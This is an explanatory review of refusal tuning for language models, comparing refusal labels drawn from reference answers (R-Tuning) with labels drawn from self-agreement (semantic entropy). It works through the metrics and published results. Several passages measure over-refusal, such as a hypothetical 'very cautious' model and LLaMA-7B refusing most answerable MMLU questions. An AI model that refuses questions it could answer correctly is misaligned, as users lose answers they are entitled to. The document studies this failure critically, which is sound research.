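# Training language models to refuse: labels from self-agreement compared with labels from reference answers

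## Two ways to decide which questions a model should refuse

Refusal tuning trains a large language model to answer some questions and reply "I don't know" to others. Its purpose is to reduce hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the problem to ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into one that follows instructions. This training supplies an answer to every question, including questions about which the model has learned nothing, so the model learns to guess.

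The procedure starts with a set of questions and an existing model. A rule divides the questions into those the model should answer and those it should refuse. The developer pairs each question in the first group with an answer and each question in the second with a stock phrase such as "I don't know the answer", then trains the model further on these pairs until it is likely to give the target replies. The training text doesn't explain why a question is in one group or the other. The model learns when to refuse only from how the questions are divided, so the choice of rule matters a great deal.

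Refusal tuning here means training a model to decline questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. Developers also train models to decline harmful requests, and *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, calls both abstention. Selective answering is a separate technique that leaves the model unchanged and withholds its answer whenever an external confidence score falls below a threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that an operator can change an external threshold at any time, whereas a refusal-tuned model's refusal rate is fixed once training ends.

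### The correctness label

The more obvious rule uses the reference answer, which is the answer a dataset records as correct. The model answers each training question once, and a checker puts the question in the "answer" group if the model's answer matches the reference and in the "refuse" group otherwise. Some versions draw several answers to each question and put it in the "refuse" group when the share of correct answers falls below a set level.

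It is difficult to decide whether an answer matches the reference. *R-Tuning* counts an answer as correct if its first few tokens (word fragments) contain the reference. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used a looser string rule, which accepts an answer if its longest sequence of words in common with the reference, gaps allowed, scores above 0.3 on a standard overlap measure. String rules work acceptably when answers are a few words long. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that when the model writes whole sentences, the overlap with a two-word reference is too small to be informative, so they used GPT-4 to judge whether the answer and the reference meant the same. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic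 Entropy*, used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for this, which was also the model they were training. Correctness labels therefore contain errors from both the dataset and the checker.

### The self-agreement label

The alternative rule needs no reference answer. It compares the model's repeated answers to the same question, on the reasoning that they will agree if the model has learned the answer and vary if it hasn't. Tjandra and colleagues used a version with the following steps.

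1. The model answers the question once at a low temperature. (Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of words.) This is the standard response.
2. The model answers the same question M = 10 more times at a high temperature.
3. A second model sorts the ten answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
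4. A formula turns the group sizes into a single number, the semantic entropy.
5. If that number exceeds a threshold, the question goes into the "refuse" group. Otherwise the model learns to give its own standard response.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which is calculated after grouping answers that mean the same thing. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If the three strings count as different answers, the entropy is 0.94, which suggests serious doubt. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

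Their original formula uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer. The form that Tjandra and colleagues took over from Farquhar and colleagues simply counts. If |C_i| is the number of answers in group i, then

SE = −Σ (|C_i|/M) ln(|C_i|/M)

where the sum runs over all the groups. With nine answers in one group and one in another, SE = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33. The range for ten samples looks like this:

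| How ten answers fall into groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.33 |
| 4–2–2–1–1 | 1.47 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |

The formula takes no account of which group is right. A 9–1 split scores 0.33 whether the nine are correct or the one is.

Tjandra and colleagues trained a separate model at each of nine entropy thresholds between 0.25 and 2.25. At the lowest threshold, the model learns to refuse a question if even one of ten sampled answers differs from the rest. At the highest, it learns to refuse only if all ten answers differ, because a single matching pair lowers the entropy to 2.16. The reference-free variant in *R-Tuning* instead marks the most uncertain half of the training questions for refusal, regardless of how many the model knows. It also counts predicted answers without grouping them by meaning, which limits it to short answers.

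Sampling settings affect the label too, since a higher temperature makes any model's answers vary more. Kuhn and colleagues found that entropy best predicted errors on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1.0 and reported little sensitivity to the details. The same question may still be above a fixed threshold at one temperature and below it at the other.

There is decent evidence that a model's sampled answers vary more when it is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues found that ten samples on a TriviaQA question contained an average of 1.89 distinct answers when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The gap was smaller on CoQA, where the model had a supporting passage to read, with averages of 1.27 and 1.77. Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separates right from wrong answers across 30 combinations of model and task. On average, it had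 a 0.79 chance of rating a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen incorrect one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The two labels will therefore agree on many questions but differ on a substantial minority.

### Where the two labels disagree

A question can draw answers that agree or scatter, and its standard response can be right or wrong. That gives four cases.

| | Standard response right | Standard response wrong |
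|---|---|---|
| **Samples agree** | Both labels: answer | Correctness label: refuse. Self-agreement label: answer |
| **Samples scatter** | Correctness label: answer. Self-agreement label: refuse | Both labels: refuse |

Farquhar and colleagues give examples that fit the two cases where the labels agree. When asked which country has fado as its national music, Llama 2 answered Portugal every time. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, it first placed the protein in the mTOR signalling pathway, then in other samples linked it to the cell's skeleton, meiosis and the breakdown of fats. The reference answer describes a lipid transfer protein. Under either rule, the model would answer the first question and refuse the second.

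The top right cell holds the consistently wrong answers. A model might learn a common misconception from its training data and repeat it in all ten samples, giving an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot detect such errors, and they reserve the word "confabulation" for wrong answers that change with the random seed. Tjandra and colleagues use the standard response to a low-entropy question as the training target, so their recipe fails to teach the model to refuse these questions and also trains it further on its own mistake.

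The bottom left cell, where the answer is correct but the samples are scattered, is more mixed. Some of these answers are correct by luck. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one, so a correctness label based on one sample would depend on which answer was drawn. In other cases the correct answer is the most common one but not dominant, as in a 4–2–2–1–1 split whose largest group is correct. At low temperature the model would probably give that answer, and a refusal would lose it. Refusing may still be the better policy across all questions with a similar split, if the most common answer is wrong for most of them.

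Grouping errors can also put a question in this cell. Llama 2 dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The grouping step separated the full dates from the bare years, which made the entropy high, although the reference answer was 1998 and most people would accept either. Such errors seem to be a minority. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found their grouping model accurate in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

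Which disagreement does more harm depends on how many questions fall into each cell, which varies with the model and the dataset. Tjandra and colleagues found that their models trained on semantic entropy mostly matched or beat those trained on correctness labels. They suggest that a model's uncertainty is a clearer training signal than whether one answer happened to be right.

### Four places where reference answers can enter

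Papers often call a method "label-free" or "unsupervised" because it marks questions for refusal without using reference answers. Such a method may still use reference answers elsewhere. They can supply the text that the model learns to produce on the questions it should answer. A developer can also use them to choose the threshold, by trying several and keeping the one that scores best on held-out questions. Evaluation nearly always requires them too, because counting wrong answers requires knowing the right ones.

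| Method | Refuse label | Training target | Threshold | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | Reference answers | Reference answers | None needed | Reference answers |
| R-Tuning, reference-free variant | Model's own samples | Reference answers | Fixed at the most uncertain half | Reference answers |
| Semantic entropy, in Tjandra and colleagues | Model's own samples | Model's standard response | Chosen with reference answers | Reference answers |

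The variant of R-Tuning in the middle row requires a labelled dataset, because every training example contains the recorded answer, followed by a statement that the model is sure or unsure. The model can learn new facts from those answers while it learns when to express doubt, and both may contribute to an improvement in its accuracy.

The semantic entropy method comes closer to working without reference answers, because its labels and training targets both come from the model. But to pick the threshold, Tjandra and colleagues scored all nine candidate models on 500 validation questions with reference answers for each dataset, compared with the 2,000 questions they trained on. A developer with no reference answers would have to set the threshold another way.

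Reference answers are hardest to avoid in evaluation, which also uses judge models. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of when models should decline to answer, uses one judge to decide whether a reply is a refusal and another to check the remaining replies against recorded answers where they exist. The refusal judge's labels matched those of human annotators on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. An error of that size could hide a small difference between two training methods.

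### What each label costs to produce

To label a question by correctness, the model generates one answer, which is then checked against the reference answer. Labeling the 2,000 training questions in a single dataset from Tjandra and colleagues therefore takes 2,000 generations and 2,000 checks.

Labeling the same 2,000 questions by self-agreement takes 20,000 sampled answers, ten per question, plus 2,000 standard responses if the model will train on its own answers. Grouping the sampled answers also requires entailment checks. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a check in both directions, so one question can require up to 90 checks, and the whole set up to 180,000.

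In practice the number of comparisons is usually much lower. If A means the same as B, anything that matches A also matches B, so each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group. When all ten answers agree, nine comparisons (18 one-way checks) are enough. Kuhn and colleagues considered the compute needed for grouping small compared with that for generating the answers, partly because there were few distinct groups and partly because their entailment model had only 1.5 billion parameters. The second reason does not always apply. The stronger of the two versions that Tjandra and colleagues tested used a 70-billion-parameter model for the entailment checks, almost nine times the size of the model they were training.

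Correctness labels, however, require reference answers. Public trivia sets already include them, so correctness labels are clearly cheaper there than self-agreement labels. For questions from a specialised field, or questions that users have typed into a product, a person with the right knowledge would have to write each answer, which may well cost more than the computing time for self-agreement labels.

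Both kinds of label describe what one version of a model could do, as Zhang and colleagues note in their 2026 comparison, so a later version needs new labels. The reference answers can be reused, so updating a correctness label takes only one generation and one check per question, while updating a self-agreement label requires sampling and grouping answers again.

### Counting the results

Papers on this topic often use four measures. Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. Accuracy on answered questions is the share of its answers that are right, not counting refusals. Over-refusal means refusing questions that the model would have answered correctly, and can be expressed as a share of those questions.

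Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong, and three kinds of training teach it to refuse without changing any of the answers it would give.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused, would have been right | Refused, would have been wrong | Coverage | Hallucination rate | Accuracy on answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
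| Refuses half at random | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Moderate | 50 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 65% | 15% | 77% | 17% |
| Very cautious | 18 | 2 | 42 | 38 | 20% | 2% | 90% | 70% |

The random refuser halves its hallucination rate without learning which questions to refuse. The very cautious model has the lowest hallucination rate and the highest accuracy on answered questions, but it refuses 42 of the 60 questions it could have answered correctly. It would look like the best model in a paper that reported only hallucination rate and accuracy on answered questions.

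Combined scores don't establish which model is best, because each assigns a fixed value to a refusal. Accuracy over all questions counts a refusal as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate counts it as a right one. Effective reliability, a score listed in the survey *Know Your Limits*, subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which puts a refusal halfway between. On that score the moderate model gets 35, the untrained model 20 and the very cautious model 16. Someone deploying a model where errors are dangerous might still reasonably prefer the very cautious one. The survey concludes that no single measure is enough.

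Over-refusal is the hardest of the four to measure because it depends on answers the model did not give. One approach is to look up what the model answered before training. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) instead runs a second pass, with a new prompt that makes the model answer every question it refused in the first. The two approaches can give different results when training has changed the model's answers as well as its refusals. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a broader definition, counting a refusal of any answerable question as over-abstention. If all 100 questions above are answerable, the moderate model's figure rises from 17% to 35% under that definition, although 25 of its 35 refusals prevented a wrong answer.

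The difference in coverage is the main obstacle when two training methods are compared. Zhang and colleagues, in the same 2026 paper, break the error rate among answered questions into parts:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the error rate before any refusals and c is coverage. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong. For the moderate model, G_ans is zero and G_dis is 25/35, which gives 0.615 − 0.385 = 0.23, the same as 15 wrong answers out of 65.

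The moderate model's higher G_dis, 71% against 47.5% for the very cautious model, does not show that it chooses its refusals better, because the highest possible score depends on how many questions a model refuses. Only 40 of the 100 questions would have drawn a wrong answer, so a model that refuses 80 cannot score above 50%. The very cautious model is close to that limit, while the moderate model, with 35 refusals, could have reached 100%. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same coverage. Self-agreement labels allow this to some extent, since a developer can move the threshold and retrain. The basic correctness label has no threshold to move, because it marks for refusal every training question the model got wrong and no others.

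## R-Tuning and its reference-free variant on ParaRel and MMLU

Zhang and colleagues made the first direct comparison of the two labels in 2023, in the paper that introduced R-Tuning. They called the reference-free variant R-Tuning-U. An early version of the paper compared the two methods on one dataset, ParaRel, where R-Tuning-U did better with every model. The final version, presented at the NAACL conference in June 2024, added a second dataset, MMLU, where R-Tuning usually did better.

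The three models were OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. All were base models, meaning they had only been pre-trained. They date from 2023 and are small by present standards.

### Same training text, different labels

R-Tuning labels each training question using a single answer from the base model. R-Tuning-U samples ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, computes their entropy, and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure".

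After that the two methods are identical. Every training example consists of a question, its reference answer, the prompt "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and either "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Zhang and colleagues call this padding. R-Tuning-U therefore still needs reference answers for its training text. The experiment is cleaner than many later ones because both models train on the same questions and answers, and differ only in which questions, and how many, are labelled "I am unsure".

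In both methods, "I am sure" or "I am unsure" always follows a correct answer in training, so the model never sees "I am unsure" after a mistake. It has to predict the phrase from the question and from how familiar the correct answer looks. When tested, it gives its own answer first, then receives the prompt and completes the words "I am". It has learned something closer to recognising a type of question than to checking the answer it has just written.

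### The two datasets

ParaRel contains short factual questions, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of (Bulgaria). Zhang and colleagues removed reworded duplicates, which left 25,133 questions in 31 domains. They treated the first 15 domains as in-domain and split those questions into 5,575 for training and 5,584 for testing. They used the 13,974 questions from the other 16 domains as an out-of-domain test set.

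MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Zhang and colleagues split it by hand into 2,448 training questions, 2,439 in-domain test questions and 9,155 out-of-domain test questions.

"Out-of-domain" here means new subject areas in the same format and from the same source, which is a mild test of how a model behaves on unfamiliar material. On MMLU, the out-of-domain questions were easier. Before any training, LLaMA-13B got 47.6% of them right, compared with 41.4% in-domain. On ParaRel they were harder, with 34.5% right out-of-domain and 41.5% in-domain.

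### Average precision

The comparison uses a single score, average precision (AP), which comes from research on detecting objects in images. The calculation starts by ranking all of a model's answers from most to least confident. For R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U, confidence is a weighted average of two probabilities, one for the answer itself and one for the "sure" or "unsure" that follows. If only the top k answers count, precision P(k) is the share of those k that are correct. Recall R(k) is the share of all the model's correct answers that fall within the top k. Zhang and colleagues then define

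AP = Σ (R(k+1) − R(k)) × P(k)

where k runs from 0 to n − 1 and n is the number of questions. Recall rises only when the next answer in the ranking is correct, so in effect AP averages the precision at each correct answer. (As printed, the formula needs a value for P(0), when no answer has yet been selected. The usual convention takes the precision just after each step, and the example below follows it.)

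Suppose a model gives five answers, three of them correct. If they are ranked correct, correct, wrong, correct, wrong, the precision at the three correct answers is 1, 1 and 0.75, and AP is 0.92. If the two wrong answers come first, the precisions are 0.33, 0.5 and 0.6, and AP is 0.48.

AP does not depend on how many questions a model would refuse. If a model ranked the questions in the same order, it would get the same AP whether its confidence was above 90% on all of them or below 10% on all of them, even though it would answer every question in the first case and refuse every question in the second. A high AP means that the ranking contains a good threshold, but it doesn't measure coverage or the hallucination rate at the point where the model itself switches from "sure" to "unsure".

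AP also depends on accuracy. If a long list of answers is ranked at random, AP is about equal to the share that are correct. One model can therefore outscore another by ranking its answers better or by getting more of them right.

### Results

R-Tuning-U scored higher than R-Tuning in 8 of the 12 combinations of dataset, domain and model, including all six on ParaRel. The table below gives the ParaRel scores as percentages. "Plain fine-tuning" means training on every question and its reference answer with no expression of certainty.

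| ParaRel test set | Model | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 93.23 | 93.33 | 92.89 |
| In-domain | LLaMA-7B | 93.64 | 94.39 | 93.32 |
| In-domain | LLaMA-13B | 94.44 | 95.39 | 94.00 |
| Out-of-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 | 71.98 | 68.42 |
| Out-of-domain | LLaMA-7B | 74.61 | 76.44 | 78.08 |
| Out-of-domain | LLaMA-13B | 77.30 | 80.87 | 64.12 |

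The choice of label changed in-domain scores by less than one point, and neither label improved much on plain fine-tuning. Out-of-domain, R-Tuning-U scored 1.8 to 3.6 points higher than R-Tuning. With LLaMA-7B, however, plain fine-tuning beat both methods.

On MMLU, R-Tuning-U outscored R-Tuning in only two of six combinations. With LLaMA-13B out-of-domain, it scored 72.66 against R-Tuning's 77.41, a larger gap than any of its leads on ParaRel.

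We can learn almost nothing about the labels from the MMLU results for OpenLLaMA-3B. Guessing among the four options gives about 25% accuracy, and the base model scored 21% in-domain and 25% out-of-domain. R-Tuning's AP was 24.96 and 24.75, about what a model would get by guessing the answers and ranking them at random. Excluding these results leaves ten informative combinations.

Zhang and colleagues reported no repeated runs or error bars, so it is hard to know how much of a 2- or 3-point difference is chance. Plain fine-tuning's out-of-domain score rises from 68 to 78 between the first two models, then drops to 64 with the largest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to poorly calibrated confidence in plain fine-tuned models. It could equally reflect variation in AP between training runs, in which case the leads on both datasets may be due to chance. The consistency across all six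 ParaRel results is some evidence of a real difference, but a given model's in-domain and out-of-domain scores are not independent evidence, since both depend on the same training data and labels.

### The fixed 50% cut

R-Tuning labels every question the model gets wrong as "unsure", so its share of "unsure" labels varies with the model's accuracy, whereas R-Tuning-U fixes that share. The base models' error rate on the in-domain test questions is a good estimate of R-Tuning's share, because the training questions come from the same subject areas.

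| Model | R-Tuning, ParaRel | R-Tuning, MMLU | R-Tuning-U, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 64% | 79% | 50% |
| LLaMA-7B | 62% | 73% | 50% |
| LLaMA-13B | 58% | 59% | 50% |

When a model gets more than half its questions wrong, the 50% cut puts some of the wrongly answered questions in the "sure" group, even if the entropy ranking is perfect. For LLaMA-7B on MMLU, the base model would have got at least 46% of the questions in that group wrong. For LLaMA-13B, the minimum is about 17% on either dataset. Including the reference answer in the training text reduces the harm, since the model learns to be sure of the right answer and not of its own mistake. The same cut would do more harm in a recipe that trained on the model's own answers.

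The difference in shares could plausibly explain why R-Tuning-U did worse on MMLU with the smaller models, but not the largest reversal, which came with LLaMA-13B. R-Tuning's share for that model is almost the same on both datasets, yet in the out-of-domain tests R-Tuning-U led by 3.6 points on ParaRel and trailed by 4.8 on MMLU.

Two of the paper's side analyses suggest another explanation. In one, Zhang and colleagues had a different model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answer each training question five times. On ParaRel, its answers varied more on questions that R-Tuning had marked "unsure" than on the others, with an average entropy of 0.74 against 0.44 when the labels came from LLaMA-13B. On MMLU the gap was narrower, at 0.46 against 0.24 with LLaMA-13B's labels and 0.40 against 0.33 with LLaMA-7B's. If the trained models behaved like GPT-3.5-turbo, agreement between answers was a weaker sign of knowledge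 on MMLU than on ParaRel. For example, a model might favour one option letter when it is guessing, which would make its answers agree even though it lacks the knowledge.

The other analysis measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. On MMLU, the questions that R-Tuning marked "unsure" had a much higher average perplexity than the rest (81 against 22 for LLaMA-13B), while on ParaRel the two groups were close (49 and 43). A model trained on MMLU may therefore have been able to identify many "unsure" questions from their wording, which would make the correctness label easier to learn there. This is a guess, because a few odd questions can dominate an average and Zhang and colleagues did not measure perplexity for R-Tuning-U's labels.

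### Coverage in the replacement variant

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of R-Tuning that produces actual refusals. It trains the model to respond with one of 16 expressions, such as "It is impossible to know", to questions the base model got wrong, and with the reference answer alone to the rest. Later papers often use "R-Tuning" to mean this version. For example, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), a study of models that look up documents before answering, describes R-Tuning as assigning "I don't know" to questions beyond the model's knowledge.

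This variant has a definite coverage, so we can calculate the measures that matter to a user from the published answer rates and accuracies. The table below shows these measures. The over-refusal figures depend on what the base model answered before training.

| Test set | Model | Coverage | Hallucination rate | Hallucination rate, plain fine-tuning | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel in-domain | LLaMA-7B | 44% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
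| ParaRel in-domain | LLaMA-13B | 44% | 6% | 33% | 17% |
| ParaRel out-of-domain | LLaMA-7B | 28% | 9% | 57% | 49% |
| ParaRel out-of-domain | LLaMA-13B | 30% | 7% | 58% | 40% |
| MMLU in-domain | LLaMA-7B | 10% | 5% | 67% | 85% |
| MMLU in-domain | LLaMA-13B | 43% | 18% | 57% | 43% |
| MMLU out-of-domain | LLaMA-7B | 13% | 6% | 61% | 82% |
| MMLU out-of-domain | LLaMA-13B | 48% | 16% | 49% | 37% |

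Correctness labels worked well on in-domain ParaRel questions. Wrong answers fell by more than four-fifths, and the trained models still answered about five in six of the questions that the base model could answer. On MMLU, LLaMA-7B reached a similar hallucination rate by refusing nearly every question. OpenLLaMA-3B answered only 6% of the in-domain MMLU questions and got 22% of those right, which is no better than guessing.

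Coverage on MMLU appears to fall much faster than the share of training questions marked for an answer. With LLaMA-13B, R-Tuning marked about 41% of the questions for an answer, and the trained model answered 43%. With LLaMA-7B, it marked about 27%, and the trained model answered 10%. A model that can't tell the two groups of questions apart will tend to give the more common response, which here was a refusal. The 50% cut in the reference-free variant could therefore change coverage considerably, even though AP would barely change. It would probably raise coverage for the smaller models on MMLU but also lead to many more wrong answers.

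Zhang and colleagues noted that combining self-agreement labels with replacement would reduce the need for reference answers, but left that experiment for future work. Tjandra and colleagues later tried a version of this idea with semantic entropy.

### Sampling when the question arrives

If disagreement between answers is a good sign of ignorance, a developer could measure it directly on each new question instead of training a model to predict it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a baseline called Vanilla-C, in which a plain fine-tuned model answers each test question ten times. The most common answer becomes the model's answer, and its share of the ten becomes the confidence, so seven matching answers give a confidence of 0.7.

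R-Tuning had a higher AP than Vanilla-C in all 12 combinations. Its lead on in-domain MMLU was under one point with OpenLLaMA-3B and more than ten points with both larger models. R-Tuning-U also beat Vanilla-C in all six ParaRel combinations, by between 4 and 12 points, and by 72.66 to 70.09 with LLaMA-13B on out-of-domain MMLU. R-Tuning-U also takes less compute in use, because it needs ten samples for each training question but none afterwards, while Vanilla-C needs ten for every question it is asked.

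The result surprised Zhang and colleagues, who had expected a direct measurement on the test question to be more accurate than a prediction learned from other questions. They tentatively suggest that learning to predict "sure" or "unsure" changes the model's internal representations in a way that also helps it answer easier questions. The accuracy figures give this some support. With the two larger models, R-Tuning-U gave more correct answers than Vanilla-C on every test set. With LLaMA-13B on out-of-domain ParaRel, its accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 40.8% for Vanilla-C. Part of R-Tuning-U's advantage in AP must come from these extra correct answers.

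A simpler explanation is that Vanilla-C is a weak baseline. It votes over ten samples, so its confidence has only ten possible values and thousands of questions tie, but AP depends on ranking them finely. Plain fine-tuning, which doesn't train the model on uncertainty and ranks answers by the model's probability for a single answer, had a higher AP than Vanilla-C in 8 of the 12 combinations. On in-domain ParaRel it was ahead by about five points with every model. The comparison is a reason to doubt this way of using samples at test time, but it is weak evidence that a trained expression of certainty is better than sampling in general.

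Zhang and colleagues also compared calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The average gap between the two was smaller for R-Tuning-U than for Vanilla-C in all 12 combinations. On ParaRel, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.13 for R-Tuning-U and from 0.23 to 0.29 for Vanilla-C. Calibration matters when choosing a threshold, but they didn't include R-Tuning in this comparison, so it doesn't help in choosing between the two labels.

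### Experiments that left out R-Tuning-U

The broadest claims in the paper concern R-Tuning alone. Zhang and colleagues trained models with R-Tuning on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval-QA, where AP was 1 to 5 points higher than with plain fine-tuning. They concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. The experiment did not include R-Tuning-U, so it did not show whether refusal learned from self-agreement labels also carries over, which a later retest examined on other datasets.

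The most striking results come from three sets of questions that have no answer. One contains requests to explain things that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. Another contains questions about invented creatures, and the third is the unanswerable part of the SelfAware dataset. Models trained with R-Tuning refused between 87% and 99% of these questions, and those trained with the replacement variant refused at least 97%. Plain fine-tuned models refused at most 35%, although their prompt allowed them to refuse.

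Every question in these tests called for a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. SelfAware also contains 2,337 answerable questions, which would have shown whether the models refused too often, but Zhang and colleagues used only the 1,032 unanswerable ones. R-Tuning's training data had more "unsure" labels than "sure" ones on both main datasets, which may partly explain its high refusal rate. R-Tuning-U, whose training labels were split evenly, might well have refused less.

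## Semantic entropy against correctness labels on four question sets

Tjandra and colleagues presented a larger comparison of the two labels at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. It started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and grouped answers by meaning. The R-Tuning experiments had used base models and counted differently worded answers as different. Semantic entropy scored better than correctness labels in most tests, but the margin was modest and the two training setups differed in more than the label.

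### Design of the experiment

The questions came from four datasets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, BioASQ covers biomedicine, and Natural Questions (NQ) contains queries people typed into Google. SQuAD contains questions crowd workers wrote about particular Wikipedia passages. Tjandra and colleagues removed the supporting text from TriviaQA and SQuAD, so the model had to answer from memory. Some SQuAD questions probably have no clear answer without their passage.

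They drew 2,500 questions at random from each dataset, trained on 2,000 and kept 500 for validation. A fifth training set combined the training questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ. They ran each experiment twice, once asking the model for sentence-length answers and once for short ones. They tested each model trained on a single dataset in-domain, on that dataset's validation questions, and out-of-domain, on each of the other three datasets. They tested the models trained on the combined set once in-domain and once out-of-domain, using SQuAD for the out-of-domain test. There were 18 tests for each answer length, or 36 in total.

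The study compared four ways of marking questions for refusal:

- R-Tuning, which here means a correctness label based on the standard response
- R-Tuning-U, which uses the entropy of the ten sampled answers without grouping them by meaning
- semantic entropy, with a small language model called DeBERTa grouping the answers
- semantic entropy, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct grouping the answers.

Every arm trained the model to respond "I don't know the answer" to questions marked for refusal and to give its own standard response to the rest. The original R-Tuning used reference answers as targets, which can teach a model new facts, but no arm here had that advantage. The R-Tuning arm still had cleaner targets than the entropy arms because a judge had accepted all the answers it used as correct, while the entropy arms also used wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

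All training used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The study used a low rank of 8, where the rank sets how many weights are added.

### Accuracy-engagement distance

Tjandra and colleagues introduced their own measure, the accuracy-engagement distance (AED). If a dataset has |D| questions, and a model answers C of them correctly and I incorrectly, then

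AED = √[(I² + (|D| − C)²) / (2|D|²)]

The formula treats a model as a point on a chart, with wrong answers along one axis and right answers up the other. A perfect model sits in the corner with |D| right answers and no wrong ones. AED is the distance from that corner, scaled so that the worst possible value is 1. Lower is therefore better. (The paper says that AED is "maximised" when the model answers every question correctly, but the formula gives 0 in that case.)

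If a model answers every question, I equals |D| − C and AED equals 1 minus accuracy. If it refuses every question, I and C are both zero and AED is √(1/2), or about 0.707. If it refuses exactly the questions it would have got wrong, AED is about 0.707 times its original error rate. Refusal can therefore reduce AED by at most about 29%, because a refused question still counts as one the model failed to answer correctly.

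The table applies the formula to the 100-question example used earlier, in which the untrained model gets 60 right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | AED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Refuses half at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.515 |
| Moderate | 50 | 15 | 35 | 0.369 |
| Very cautious | 18 | 2 | 80 | 0.580 |
| Refuses only what it would get wrong | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.283 |
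| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.707 |

AED penalises the model that refuses at random and the very cautious model, which a hallucination rate alone would not. It also compresses differences between models. The moderate model cuts wrong answers from 40 to 15, yet its AED improves by only 0.031, so even a gap that small between two training methods may matter.

AED has a built-in threshold for when a model should refuse. Refusing one more question lowers AED only if the model's chance of getting it wrong is greater than (|D| − C)/(|D| − C + I). This threshold is one half for a model that answers everything and 50/65, or 77%, for the moderate model. If the moderate model refused a question it had a 70% chance of getting wrong, its AED would therefore get worse, though a developer who worries more about errors than lost answers would probably want that refusal.

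### Results

Each figure below is a mean AED over several datasets. "Untuned" is Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any refusal tuning.

| Test | Semantic entropy, Llama grouping | Semantic entropy, DeBERTa grouping | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, in-domain | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Short answers, in-domain | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
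| Sentences, out-of-domain | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
| Short answers, out-of-domain | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

With Llama grouping, semantic entropy had a lower mean AED than R-Tuning in 33 of the 36 individual tests, 16 of them with sentences and 17 with short answers. All three of R-Tuning's wins and eight of its losses were by less than 0.01. The 36 tests are not fully independent, because they come from only ten combinations of training set and answer length, and one unusually good or bad model could affect up to four results.

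The paper's introduction claims a reduction in hallucination rates of up to 30.1% for long answers, but this figure is a reduction in AED, which can fall because a model gives more right answers as well as because it gives fewer wrong ones. It compares semantic entropy, which scored 0.364, with R-Tuning-U, which scored 0.521 and also doesn't use reference answers to mark questions for refusal. Against R-Tuning, the reductions are 8.8% in-domain and 7.3% out-of-domain for sentences, and 8.7% in-domain and 6.9% out-of-domain for short answers.

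R-Tuning-U did so badly on sentence-length answers because ten sampled sentences are rarely identical, even if they all name the same city. Nearly every question therefore has an entropy close to the maximum and is marked for refusal. On BioASQ, its in-domain AED was 0.654, about what the untuned model would score by answering a random 12% of the questions and refusing the rest.

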